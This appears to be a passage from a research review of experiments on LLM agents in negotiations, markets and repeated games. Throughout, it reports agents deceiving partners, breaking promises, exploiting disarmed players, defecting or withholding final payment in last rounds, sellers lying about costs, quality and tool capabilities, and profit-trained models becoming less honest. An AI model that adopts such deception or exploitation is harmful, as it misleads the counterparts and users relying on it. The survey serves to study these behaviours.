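Ratings alone did not clearly improve results, statistically, for either model with any method. Advice improved Grok's results by up to 23 points compared with having no ratings. It helped Gemini little more than ratings alone did, even though Gemini was better at identifying the saboteur when it chose its own criteria.

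The voting rule explains much of this. A deal can pass with one rejection, but the saboteur casts that one, so every honest party has to vote yes and each has a veto in practice. For example, if a hard bargainer with a threshold of 67 rejects an offer worth 77 to hold out for 92, the deal fails.

Distrusting the saboteur does not solve this problem. The agents acted on their distrust, accepting only 15% to 28% of the saboteur's proposals, compared with 48% to 60% of those from honest parties. But refusing bad proposals does not produce a deal. A deal also requires a hard bargainer to infer from the low rating that the saboteur will vote no, so the hard bargainer's own vote will decide the outcome.

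In games with two hard bargainers, about 90% of Gemini's failed games with ratings included a near miss, in which an honest proposal acceptable to all four honest parties failed because one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. For Grok, the figure was up to 48%. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases it noted that its own vote was decisive. Some agents instead rejected a good deal because they expected it to fail anyway.

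To test whether the advice improved the ratings or how agents used them, the researchers gave Grok the advice along with ratings it had formed without that advice. In groups with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by an average of 25 points over ratings alone, almost as much as when Grok also formed its ratings with the advice. When the researchers replaced the ratings with random numbers, the advice produced no clear gain over having no ratings. Agents therefore needed both accurate ratings and an explanation of how to use them.

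Agents can also distrust the wrong party. When Gemini used the fixed measures, most of the proposers it distrusted were honest hard bargainers. A party that rejects many deals because it wants more looks much like one that wants no deal.

Not every model has these problems. Without any ratings, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of games, and almost none of those deals fell below a party's threshold. GPT-5.4-Mini agreed in 95.5%, but 14.7% of its deals were worse than no deal for a party that accepted them. With its reasoning phase switched off, it agreed in 99.5% of games, and the share of such bad deals rose to 67.8%. A group that nearly always agrees may therefore have limited the saboteur's influence, or it may be accepting bad deals.

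The same model usually played all five parties, so a high agreement rate may also mean that the model was a poor saboteur. In experiments that mixed models, a saboteur running on Grok was harder to identify than one running on Gemini and usually led to fewer agreements. The main experiments always included a saboteur, so they do not show how often the honest agents would have agreed without one.

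### Private deals at another player's expense

Some groups do not need a common agreement, and members can make private deals against one another. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a four-player conquest game based on Risk. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two of the map's four regions, and the first to do so wins. Players can negotiate in private, promise not to attack each other, and place troops on another player's territory to help that player. The rules do not enforce promises.

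In one game, the yellow player hid from blue that their goals conflicted, then allied with both blue and green. It persuaded blue to attack green, accepted more help from blue, and then attacked blue to win. Green could not see the conversation that led blue to attack it, so better bargaining with yellow might not have protected it.

The researchers changed one player's instructions and replayed the same 162 starting positions. The players ran on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and several weaker ones.

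| Change to one player | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| Propose deals in its own favour | 30.9% |
| Ask others for troops | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |
| Negotiate with only one partner | 16.7% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |

With more demanding proposals, the player closed 95.1% of its negotiations, compared with 93.9% before. The share of deals that one side accepted without a counteroffer fell from 68.5% to 51.5%. The other agents were evidently willing to settle for less, just as agents conceded readily in two-party talks. Unlike Liu and colleagues' unyielding sellers, this player was still trying to reach a deal.

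The instruction to be demanding also made the player less honest. It deceived in 30.3% of negotiations, up from 21.1%, and kept fewer of its promises. GPT-5.2 judged deception from the messages and the player's private reasons. Some of the extra wins may have come from deception rather than tougher terms. The instruction to deceive raised the deception rate to 83.0% but produced only three more wins than the instruction to be demanding, far too few to show that lying works better than hard bargaining.

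The increases over the original 22.2% are also uncertain. They amount to 14 to 17 extra wins in 162 games, and O'Neill and colleagues tested five changes, which makes it more likely that one would appear to help by chance. If every game had a winner, the other three players' average chance of winning fell from 25.9% to about 23% when the fourth became demanding or deceptive, so a hostile player can gain a lot without any one opponent losing much. The study does not report which opponents lost, so it is unclear whether the player exploited its negotiating partners or used them against someone else.

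People were tough opponents even without special instructions. In 82 games, each against three agents, they won 41.5%, while agents in the same starting positions won 22.0%. People promised troops in 0.06 agreements per deal, compared with 0.38 for the agents, but received slightly more troop promises than the agents did. Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as people did, although it was more generous with its promises.

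### Early agents failed to stop a conqueror

A group can also deter a hostile member by threatening to punish it. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) tested whether early agents could do this in a seven-player version of the board game Diplomacy. Each year, a player earns one point for every supply centre it controls, minus one for every military unit it keeps. Everyone can do well by disarming, but a disarmed player is easy to attack.

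Mukobi and colleagues proved that on a simplified board with at least six players, mutual disarmament can be stable if everyone is ready to seize the centres of a player that attacks. The one exception is when the players disarm too late to retaliate before the game ends. Otherwise, the earlier they disarm, the more they all earn, but the more they depend on acting together against an attacker.

The researchers then built a player to exploit this weakness. It began as an ordinary GPT-4 agent. After three years, or once the others had ten or fewer units between them, it switched to a program trained with reinforcement learning to conquer territory. When it held more than ten centres, or when only two years remained, it switched back to GPT-4, disarmed and collected its points.

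One such exploiter profited at the expense of the other six agents. Those six left their centres undefended, kept disarming beside an aggressive neighbour and did not organise a joint response. They still described the exploiter's motives as peaceful long after it had begun to attack. Two exploiters together took more of the map from the others, but they had to share it, so the less successful one gained less than a lone exploiter did.

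The researchers had first told language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well than the trained program. They ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The agents also ran on models from 2023. The newer agents in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* were much quicker to recognise an adversary, but they had an advantage because they were asked to rate every counterpart after each game.

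## Betrayal and retaliation in repeated games

An attacker exploited the early agents in *Welfare Diplomacy* because they did not retaliate. But an agent that retaliates too much can turn a single betrayal into a lasting loss for both sides. Researchers study both mistakes with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

If two traders swap goods every month, cooperating means sending what they promised and defecting means sending nothing. Both choose at the same time in each round. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's.

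| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always pays more in a single round, but two players who always cooperate score three times as much as two who always defect.

### What one betrayal costs

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and both players cooperate until A defects in round 3. A scores 5 in that round and B scores 0. Their totals depend on how both play the remaining seven rounds.

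| What happens | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| A never defects | 30 | 30 |
| B ignores the betrayal, and both cooperate | 32 | 27 |
| B defects in round 4 only, and A keeps cooperating | 29 | 29 |
| From round 4, each copies the other's last move | 26 | 26 |
| B defects from round 4 on, and A from round 5 on | 17 | 17 |
| B never retaliates, and A keeps defecting | 46 | 6 |

With either brief or permanent punishment, each player has 11 points after round 4. Six more rounds of cooperation add 18 points to each player's total, while six rounds of mutual defection add only 6. Permanent punishment leaves each player with 12 fewer points than brief punishment followed by forgiveness.

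Brief punishment is also enough to deter the betrayal. A ends with 29 points, compared with 30 if it had never defected and 32 if B had ignored the betrayal. Permanent punishment is a stronger threat, but it also lowers B's score if A defects anyway.

Grim trigger is the strategy of permanently punishing a defection. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. When both players use tit for tat, one defection can lead them to retaliate in turn for the rest of the game, as in the fourth row. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes players that react to the last move by *p*, the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, and *q*, the probability of cooperating after the other player defects. Tit for tat has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. Generous tit for tat raises *q* above zero, so the retaliation eventually stops.

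If players know which round is last, a selfish player will defect in it because nobody can punish the defection afterward. If both players expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Defection in a game of known length is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

### Early models held grudges or forgave too much

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection, even when the researchers changed the order or names of the options. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round 3.

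GPT-4 lost no points through this apparent grudge. The program went on cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so constant defection earned the most points. GPT-4 also defected in every round when it was told in advance exactly what the program would do. An experiment can show that a grudge harms the agent only if the partner can stop cooperating in return.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) also used opponents that did not react. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. When that probability was below about 60%, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 played most like grim trigger. Above it, they played most like a player that always cooperates. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its opponent never defected.

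Forgiving the opponent's defections lowered an agent's score here. With the payoffs above, an agent that always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 70% of the time averages 2.1 points a round, while one that always defects averages 3.8. Llama 3 therefore earned more by defecting than the other models did by cooperating, though it would probably have earned less from a partner that retaliated.

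Llama 2 also had a clearer weakness against an opponent that always defected. The model began defecting within about ten rounds, but then drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50. Fontana and colleagues fixed this by showing the model only the last ten rounds. The other two models did not have the problem.

All of these models are long out of date, but the amount of history an agent sees can still affect how it reasons about retaliation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives an example from a different game. Llama-4-Scout weighed the risk of punishment in the next few rounds when it saw two past rounds, but when it saw 80, it summarised them as stable cooperation and referred to tit for tat.

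### Generous and extortionate partners

In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), five small open-weight models played 30-round games against four programs, two extortionate and two generous. Each program's chance of cooperating depended on what both players had done in the previous round.

The stronger extortionate program starts by defecting. After that, it cooperates 69% of the time if both players cooperated in the previous round, 54% of the time if it defected and the agent cooperated, and never if the agent defected. The stronger generous program always cooperates after the agent has cooperated, and sometimes after the agent has defected.

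Jung and colleagues use two measures:

- **Partner gap:** the agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones.
- **Drop after exploitation:** its cooperation rate after a round of mutual cooperation minus its rate after a round in which it cooperated and the partner defected.

A partner gap near zero means the agent treats both kinds of partner alike. A negative drop means it cooperates more after a betrayal.

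| Model | Partner gap | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (7B) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reminder | +0.80 | +0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reminder | −0.10 | −0.18 |

Of the five models, only the first three reason at length before they answer. Qwen3-8B's drop of 0.93 means that it cooperated at least 93% of the time after mutual cooperation and at most 7% of the time after its partner had exploited it. Llama-3.1-8B became more cooperative after a betrayal.

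Retaliation did not improve an agent's score against these particular programs, although Jung and colleagues call Llama's behaviour "passive compliance" and treat it as a weakness. By the published probabilities, an agent that always cooperates with the stronger extortionate program averages about 55 points over 30 rounds, while one that always defects gets 30. The extortioner unfairly takes about 113 points from the cooperative agent, but an agent that refuses to be exploited loses almost half its own score. The reasoning models' results against extortion clustered near the payoff for mutual defection.

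Retaliation could still make sense against a real trader, who might offer better terms after losing business. These programs follow fixed rules, so they cannot learn to do this. The two measures therefore show whether a model can tell partners apart and whether it punishes betrayal, but not whether the punishment helps the model.

The last two rows show results for agents given a reminder that the move with the best immediate payoff may not give the highest total. The reminder made Qwen cooperate more steadily with generous partners but changed Llama's behavior very little. Without it, Qwen often calculated the expected payoff of a single round. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns 4*p* + 1 and cooperating earns 3*p*, so defecting always looks better. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out how the partner will respond in the next round.

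### A betrayal followed by a peace offering

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, staged both a betrayal and an attempt to make up for it. Their Gemini Pro agents played a market game in which two firms each choose how much to produce. Higher total output lowers the price, and a firm that produces *x*₁ while its rival produces *x*₂ earns *x*₁(15 − *x*₁ − *x*₂).

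By round 5, both agents were producing 3.75, which gives the highest joint profit. In round 6, the researchers raised the rival's output to 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75. The agent retaliated by producing 5.0. In round 7, the researchers cut the rival's output to 2.5 as a peace offering, and the agent went back to 3.75. The table shows the profits the formula gives for each pair of outputs.

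| Situation | Agent's output | Rival's output | Agent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Betrayal without retaliation | 3.75 | 5.625 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Betrayal with retaliation | 5.0 | 5.625 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| Peace offering accepted | 3.75 | 2.5 | 32.8 | 21.9 |

The retaliation was useful deterrence. It made the betrayal unprofitable for the rival and even raised the agent's own profit slightly. The agent stopped retaliating as soon as the rival backed down, and it did not exploit the concession, although producing 6.25 against the rival's 2.5 would have earned it 39.1.

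However, the test is a single scripted example, and the agent may have been following advice, since the researchers' instructions in a related game told agents to match cooperative moves and punish exploitation. The agent also broke the cooperation itself near the end of the game, raising its output to 4.5 in round 9 and 5.25 in the final round.

### Aggressive strategies and accidental betrayals

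In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each wording of the request. The researchers turned the strategies into programs that played each other in 1,000-round matches. In one version, the model also criticised and revised its strategy before the tournament.

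The table shows average points per round for the strategy named first in each column.

| Model and version | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against aggressive | Cooperative against cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.81 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4o, revised | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.20 | 2.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic | 1.42 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 2.99 |
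| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.87 | 2.86 |

GPT-4o's basic aggressive strategies beat their cooperative opponents but scored much less than they would have by cooperating. The cooperative strategies generally opened with cooperation and then played something like tit for tat, so they soon retaliated against aggression. The neutral strategies behaved almost the same way. After revision, the aggressive strategies cooperated more, and both sides scored higher.

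Cooperative players still suffered when they met an aggressive one. Their payoff gap was 1.45 points a round with GPT-4o's basic strategies and 0.46 with the revised ones. Against the basic aggressive strategies, an aggressive strategy did better than a cooperative one, 1.81 to 1.55. Responding aggressively can therefore be better when the opponent will not change.

The researchers then gave each player a 10% chance in every round of accidentally making the opposite of its chosen move. Two players that always tried to cooperate would still average 2.89 points per round. Claude's basic cooperative strategies averaged only 2.07 against each other, and GPT-4o's averaged 2.62. Most of Claude's loss therefore came from how its strategies reacted to the accidents. Claude's average rose to 2.51 when it first had to plan for a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation between diplomats.

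An apparent betrayal in a real market may be an accident, such as a late delivery or a payment that a bank has blocked. An agent that treats every one as an attack will provoke fights with honest partners. But if it is tolerant, dishonest partners can pass off deliberate betrayals as mistakes.

Willis and colleagues saw signs of this in simulated populations of 12 players, in which successful players were more likely to be copied. When each type started with equal numbers, GPT-4o's aggressive players took over in 13% to 19% of runs without accidents and 16% to 28% of runs with them, both below the 33% expected by chance. But when eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, GPT-4o's basic aggressive strategies took over in 66% of runs without accidents.

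### Last rounds and apologies in newer models

The largest recent comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models on 38 games and found large differences between them. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. In one example, after the partner had defected twice in a row, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated, while GPT-5 Nano defected.

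Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth and final round of cooperation games, when its partner could defect without risking punishment. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10. A partner that behaves this way can seem reliable until the last payment or delivery is due. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly withheld the final payment in the catering contracts after receiving all the goods.

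These tendencies also change from one model version to the next. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that tests its agent's response to betrayal would have to retest it after each update.

An agent can also try to repair the damage by apologising. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents how their last round had supposedly ended and let each one apologise. Each agent then saw the other's decision and message before choosing its next move. In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also offer compensation by taking over some of its partner's penalty points. Both agents in a pair always ran on the same model.

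Apologies did not reliably predict what followed. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after mutual cooperation. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, but kept defecting even when the partner cooperated. After one agent had betrayed the other, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Claude or Mistral.

The agents in these tests read about a betrayal instead of playing through one. The game ended after the next move, so restored trust had no future value, and the compensation changed only the penalties that the agents saw. An agent that defected after apologising may have been treating the game as a single round. Still, the results suggest that an agent should judge an apology by the counterpart's next few moves.

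### How much these games reveal about bargaining

The prisoner's dilemma is a matrix game, so a small table of moves and payoffs describes it completely. It captures an important part of commerce, which is whether parties keep promises that nobody enforces. It fits price agreements between rival firms better than it fits haggling over a single sale.

In haggling, the parties also have to divide a surplus. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma always gives each player 3 points, so there is nothing to divide and no way to concede too much. Refusing a deal also differs from defecting, because a defector can gain by making a cooperative partner worse off, while a buyer that walks away leaves both sides with nothing from the deal. When anger led buyers to abandon price talks, they gave up a good deal but did not betray the seller.

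Affonso argues that cooperation and bargaining are separate traits. In his demand games, models asked for between 32% and 51% of the total, and he reports that their demands did not depend on how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. But he reports that Anthropic's models, which were among the most cooperative, demanded 32% to 41%, and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more. That pattern suggests some connection, so it is unclear whether the traits are separate.

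Communication can determine whether models cooperate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview played a repeated group game in which players could punish one another. They cooperated perfectly when they could exchange messages and never cooperated when they could not. A model that defects when it cannot communicate may therefore be cooperative in a negotiation, where the parties can explain themselves and make promises.

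*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) added conversation to a game with the payoffs in the first table. Four small models with assigned personalities each talked to GPT-4.1 mini before every choice to split (cooperate) or steal (defect). Both sides split in about 74% of 2,400 rounds, one side exploited the other in fewer than 11%, and both stole in the remaining 15% or more. Talk of vengeance was more frequent when players stole, but the study does not show whether that talk provoked the stealing.

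Matrix games are also a poor guide to how people will respond to betrayal. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that none of twelve models cooperated at a rate within the 20% to 50% range typical of people in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of Affonso's models fell within that range, including GPT-5.4 at 48.4%, so the comparison with people depends on the models and the set-up.

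A better test of retaliation in bargaining would let agents negotiate repeatedly, break their agreements and respond to one another. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) has some of these features, with six simulated countries negotiating tariffs and trade shares over five years. It reports agreement rates and economic results, but not how often one country answers another's tariff with its own. Researchers could measure retaliation by imposing a tariff on one country in some runs but not others, then comparing that country's later tariffs and economic results.

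## Sellers that lie about their goods or their costs

A buyer may never discover that a seller lied about its costs, and may discover a lie about quality only after paying. A broken promise is easier to detect because the goods or the payment fail to arrive. For both kinds of lie, the main questions are whether buyer agents believe it and whether it earns the seller more than the truth would have.

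### Misleading claims in price talks

*Used Car Salesbots?* had a buyer and a seller bargain over groceries such as rice and bread. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's reservation price was always above the seller's, so a deal that benefited both was always possible.

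The researchers varied who knew the other side's reservation price: both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither. An agent that wasn't told the price knew only a range. For example, a buyer of rice knew that the seller's reservation price was between $1.20 and $2.10. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself 80 times under each condition.

GPT-5.2 acted as an outside judge. Given each conversation and both true limits, it scored the informed agent's honesty and the uninformed agent's credulity.

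| Score | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright about its limit | Ignores or questions everything |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages but is distrustful |
| 2 | Withholds information but does not mislead | Weighs claims critically |
| 3 | Is fairly open but pursues its own interest | Tends to trust claims |
| 4 | Helps the other side at its own expense | Trusts at its own expense |

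When only one side was informed, its honesty averaged 1.01 to 1.26, depending on the model and role, while the other side's credulity averaged 2.25 to 2.69. So informed agents regularly misled their partners, who were slightly too trusting.

The informed agents still got the smaller share of the surplus. The table compares their average shares with what the same role earned when both sides were informed.

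| Model | Seller, both informed | Seller, only seller informed | Buyer, both informed | Buyer, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.481 | 0.287 | 0.519 | 0.318 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.436 | 0.281 | 0.564 | 0.351 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.455 | 0.327 | 0.533 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.499 | 0.408 | 0.501 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.426 | 0.417 | 0.561 | 0.345 |

Bargaining theory predicts the opposite, because an informed seller can ask for a price just below the buyer's limit and refuse to move. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the misleading claims were not credible enough to affect the price and that the uninformed side's opening offer acted as an anchor. Knowing the other side's limit may also have led the informed side to make a more modest opening offer. A seller that knows the buyer can pay at most $2.64 has little reason to ask for $3.20, whereas a buyer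 that doesn't know the seller's limit may open well below it.

Some lies may have got sellers a higher price. In one conversation in which neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller could accept as little as $1.32 for a loaf of bread. It claimed that $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time, and later that it could not go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus. Opus sellers averaged 46% in such conversations. The study does not compare prices in conversations with and without lies, so the seller might have done as well without lying.

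Comparing the models doesn't show whether lying raised earnings either. Each model played both sides, so its two shares added up to nearly one and had to average about one half whether or not lying helped. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore earned about as much as the others, even though it was the least honest of the five.

### What training for profit changed

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to bargain for profit. The agent's reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, whether or not it was honest. They used two reinforcement-learning algorithms: GRPO, which Liu and colleagues used for their haggling buyer, and a variant called CISPO. The table shows how results changed when a trained seller that knew the buyer's limit faced an untrained buyer.

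| Change after training the seller | GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|
| Price, as a share of the surplus | +0.345 | +0.472 |
| Seller's honesty score | −0.438 | −0.716 |
| Talks that ended in a deal | −13 points | −28 points |
| Seller's average result | +0.313 | +0.184 |
| Buyer's average result | −0.509 | −0.660 |

The CISPO seller's honesty fell further and it got higher prices, but it also lost more deals and gained less overall. Its average price was above the buyer's limit, although the buyer was told in its instructions that it could always buy elsewhere at that limit, so paying more was an avoidable mistake. The buyer was a small model without a reasoning phase, so the result is weak evidence of how stronger buyers would do.

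Trained buyers also paid less and became less honest. When one model was trained to play both roles against itself, prices shifted towards the seller and fewer talks ended in a deal. With the CISPO training algorithm, when only the buyer was informed, the share of the available surplus that the two sides captured together fell from 90.0% to 83.1%.

The extra profit may not have come from lying. The paper compares a model's opening messages before and after it learned both roles, in talks over a bag of salt that the buyer could value at no more than $6.17. Both sellers made bland remarks about a fair price, but the untrained one asked for $5.50 and the trained one for $7.00. The judge gave the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0. The trained seller may have lied in the second round, which the paper does not print. But the judge may also have penalised the higher asking price,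 in which case part of the measured fall in honesty is a rise in aggressiveness.

### Quality that buyers discover after paying

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a market without haggling in which sellers could lie about quality. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, traded for ten rounds. Each seller chose both the true quality of its goods and the quality it advertised.

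A high-quality item cost $4 to make and was worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality one cost $2 and was worth $4. The platform priced items advertised as high quality at $8 and those advertised as low quality at $3. Buyers learned the true quality after paying and could then rate the seller.

In one version of the market, sellers could also attach a warrant, a sum they forfeited if the advertisement was false. For goods advertised as high quality, the sum was $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge a warrant and received the $8 if the challenge succeeded.

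| One sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, advertised honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |
| The same, with a warrant and a successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false warrant with probability *p*, the seller earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. When *p* exceeds one quarter, that average is less than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale. A buyer that discovers the lie gains $7 by challenging it.

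To find out which weaknesses of the rating system attracted sellers, Lei and colleagues interviewed them in every round of the no-warrant market. In each interview, the sellers chose between exploiting a weakness and behaving honestly, and their answers did not enter their memory of the game.

| Weakness | What the seller could do | Chose to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| The market is about to close | Sell low quality in the last round | 100% |
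| Sellers can reset their identity | Erase bad reviews and start again | 63% |
| New sellers have no history | Sell low quality at the start | 43% |
| Sellers can buy a good rating | Cut prices to build a reputation quickly | 23% |
| Ratings appear late | Cheat before buyers find out | 16% |

These answers probably overstate how often sellers would cheat. When asked about identities, every seller was told that it had earned bad reviews through fraud, even if it had been honest. In the game itself, sellers reset their identities about 11 times in 100 turns. Lei and colleagues also give two figures for low-quality goods advertised as high quality, 26% of units in the results on these weaknesses and about 13% in the comparison with warrants. They do not explain the difference.

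The comparison below shows averages over five runs. Counterfeits are low-quality goods sold as high quality.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality goods sold honestly | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality goods sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

Buyers gained nearly twice as much with warrants, but only about $127 of the extra $709 came from avoiding counterfeits. The rest came from sellers making more high-quality goods. The totals exactly match what they would be if no buyer had ever won a challenge, so the remaining counterfeits probably carried no warrant and still earned $6 each. Warrants were optional, and a purely selfish seller would have cheated without one. The rules therefore did not make cheating unprofitable, and the improvement seems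 to reflect how GPT-4o responded to the option of a warrant.

The buyers had ample budgets and bought everything, so the experiment barely tests whether they believed the advertisements. Lying was profitable for the sellers here because nobody refused to buy. Buying blindly was a reasonable gamble, because it is profitable on average as long as fewer than half of the goods advertised as high quality are counterfeit, and with ratings only, about 17% were. Buyers could still have done better by avoiding sellers with bad ratings.

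The size of the warrants' benefit is also uncertain. In further tests, Lei and colleagues posted messages to the sellers about rising fees, a price war or an overdue loan, and warrants raised the buyers' total gain by only $99 to $152. The messages were expected to increase cheating, but with ratings alone, sellers sold seven to ten counterfeits per run, compared with 46 in the original market. The sellers could also talk to one another in these tests, which may have changed their behaviour.

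### Inflated claims about real software tools

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with real goods whose quality they could measure. They chose 20 data tools from an online store, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. They ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 kinds of data it returned, so they knew which tools could answer each of 360 questions. A typical question asked for one fact, such as a product's rating or an account's follower count.

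Each tool had a seller agent, which saw a real sample of the tool's output, all the current descriptions and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get the tool chosen more often. Before each of 19 rounds, sellers could rewrite their descriptions in up to 300 characters. Buyers running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol chose a tool from the descriptions alone, with no ratings and no memory of earlier questions.

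Tang and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the seller's own sample contradicted it, which separates dishonest claims from honest errors about what a tool usually returns. Sellers on all five models added claims that their tools could not reliably meet. In the last round, descriptions by Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.7 unsupported claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while no other model averaged more than 0.8.

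| | Vendors' original descriptions | Four other seller models | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, Amazon | 87–89% | 80% or more | 29–31% |
| Questions answered, Instagram | 74–80% | 75–93% | 40% |
| Best tool's share of choices, Amazon | 63% | 21–70% | 11% |
| Best tool's share of choices, Instagram | 80% | 43–86% | 16% |

With Gemini sellers, buyers did little better than random choice, which would have answered 28% of the Amazon questions and 35% of the Instagram ones. The sellers had copied the most popular descriptions until the tools sounded alike, and buyers took the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of questions. The order was random, so this amounted to guessing. The false claims harmed buyers by making the true ones useless, though buyers may not have believed any particular lie.

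Lying helped the sellers of bad tools win buyers. When tools had their vendors' original descriptions, no buyer chose one that could answer fewer than a tenth of the questions. After Gemini rewrote the descriptions, buyers picked such tools in between 867 and 1,926 of the 7,200 choices in each market. One of them, a database of seller contacts, could answer none of the Amazon questions, and buyers chose it only when its seller described it as a source of product data.

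Milder exaggeration hurt the best seller more than the buyers. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sellers on Amazon, the best tool's share fell from about 63% to 21%, but buyers mostly switched to other tools that worked. The buyers had no ratings or memory, which probably made the market unusually vulnerable. All ten sellers in each market used the same model, so the experiment does not show how much damage one dishonest seller would do among honest ones.

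### One deceiver behind several sellers

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. Buyers had sellers' ratings and a memory of their own purchases. One deceiver controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. When one of its identities fell below a rating of 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new identity rated 0.8. The researchers programmed this scheme, so the experiment tests how well buyers resist deception, not whether sellers choose to lie.

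The buyers resisted fairly well. The deceiver received less than 5% of the market's revenue when it used three false identities. When it used nine, it controlled three quarters of the sellers but received only 10% to 17% of the revenue, depending on whether the buyers used Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the ratings of the false identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5.

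A few successful lies could still cost buyers a lot of money. A car in mint condition was worth $50,000 to a buyer and sold for at least $42,500, while a poor car was worth $5,000. A buyer that paid $42,500 gained $7,500 if the car was mint but lost $37,500 if it was poor. Suspicion also hurt honest sellers, since buyers made about ten bids per round with three false identities but only six with nine.

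Karten and colleagues then warned Gemini buyers that some sellers misrepresent quality, gave them a list of normal prices and advised them to check ratings. When the deceiver used six false identities, these measures reduced its share of revenue by about 30% without greatly reducing trade. The buyers' average result rose from a large loss to nearly break-even. These figures are rough because each condition had only three runs.

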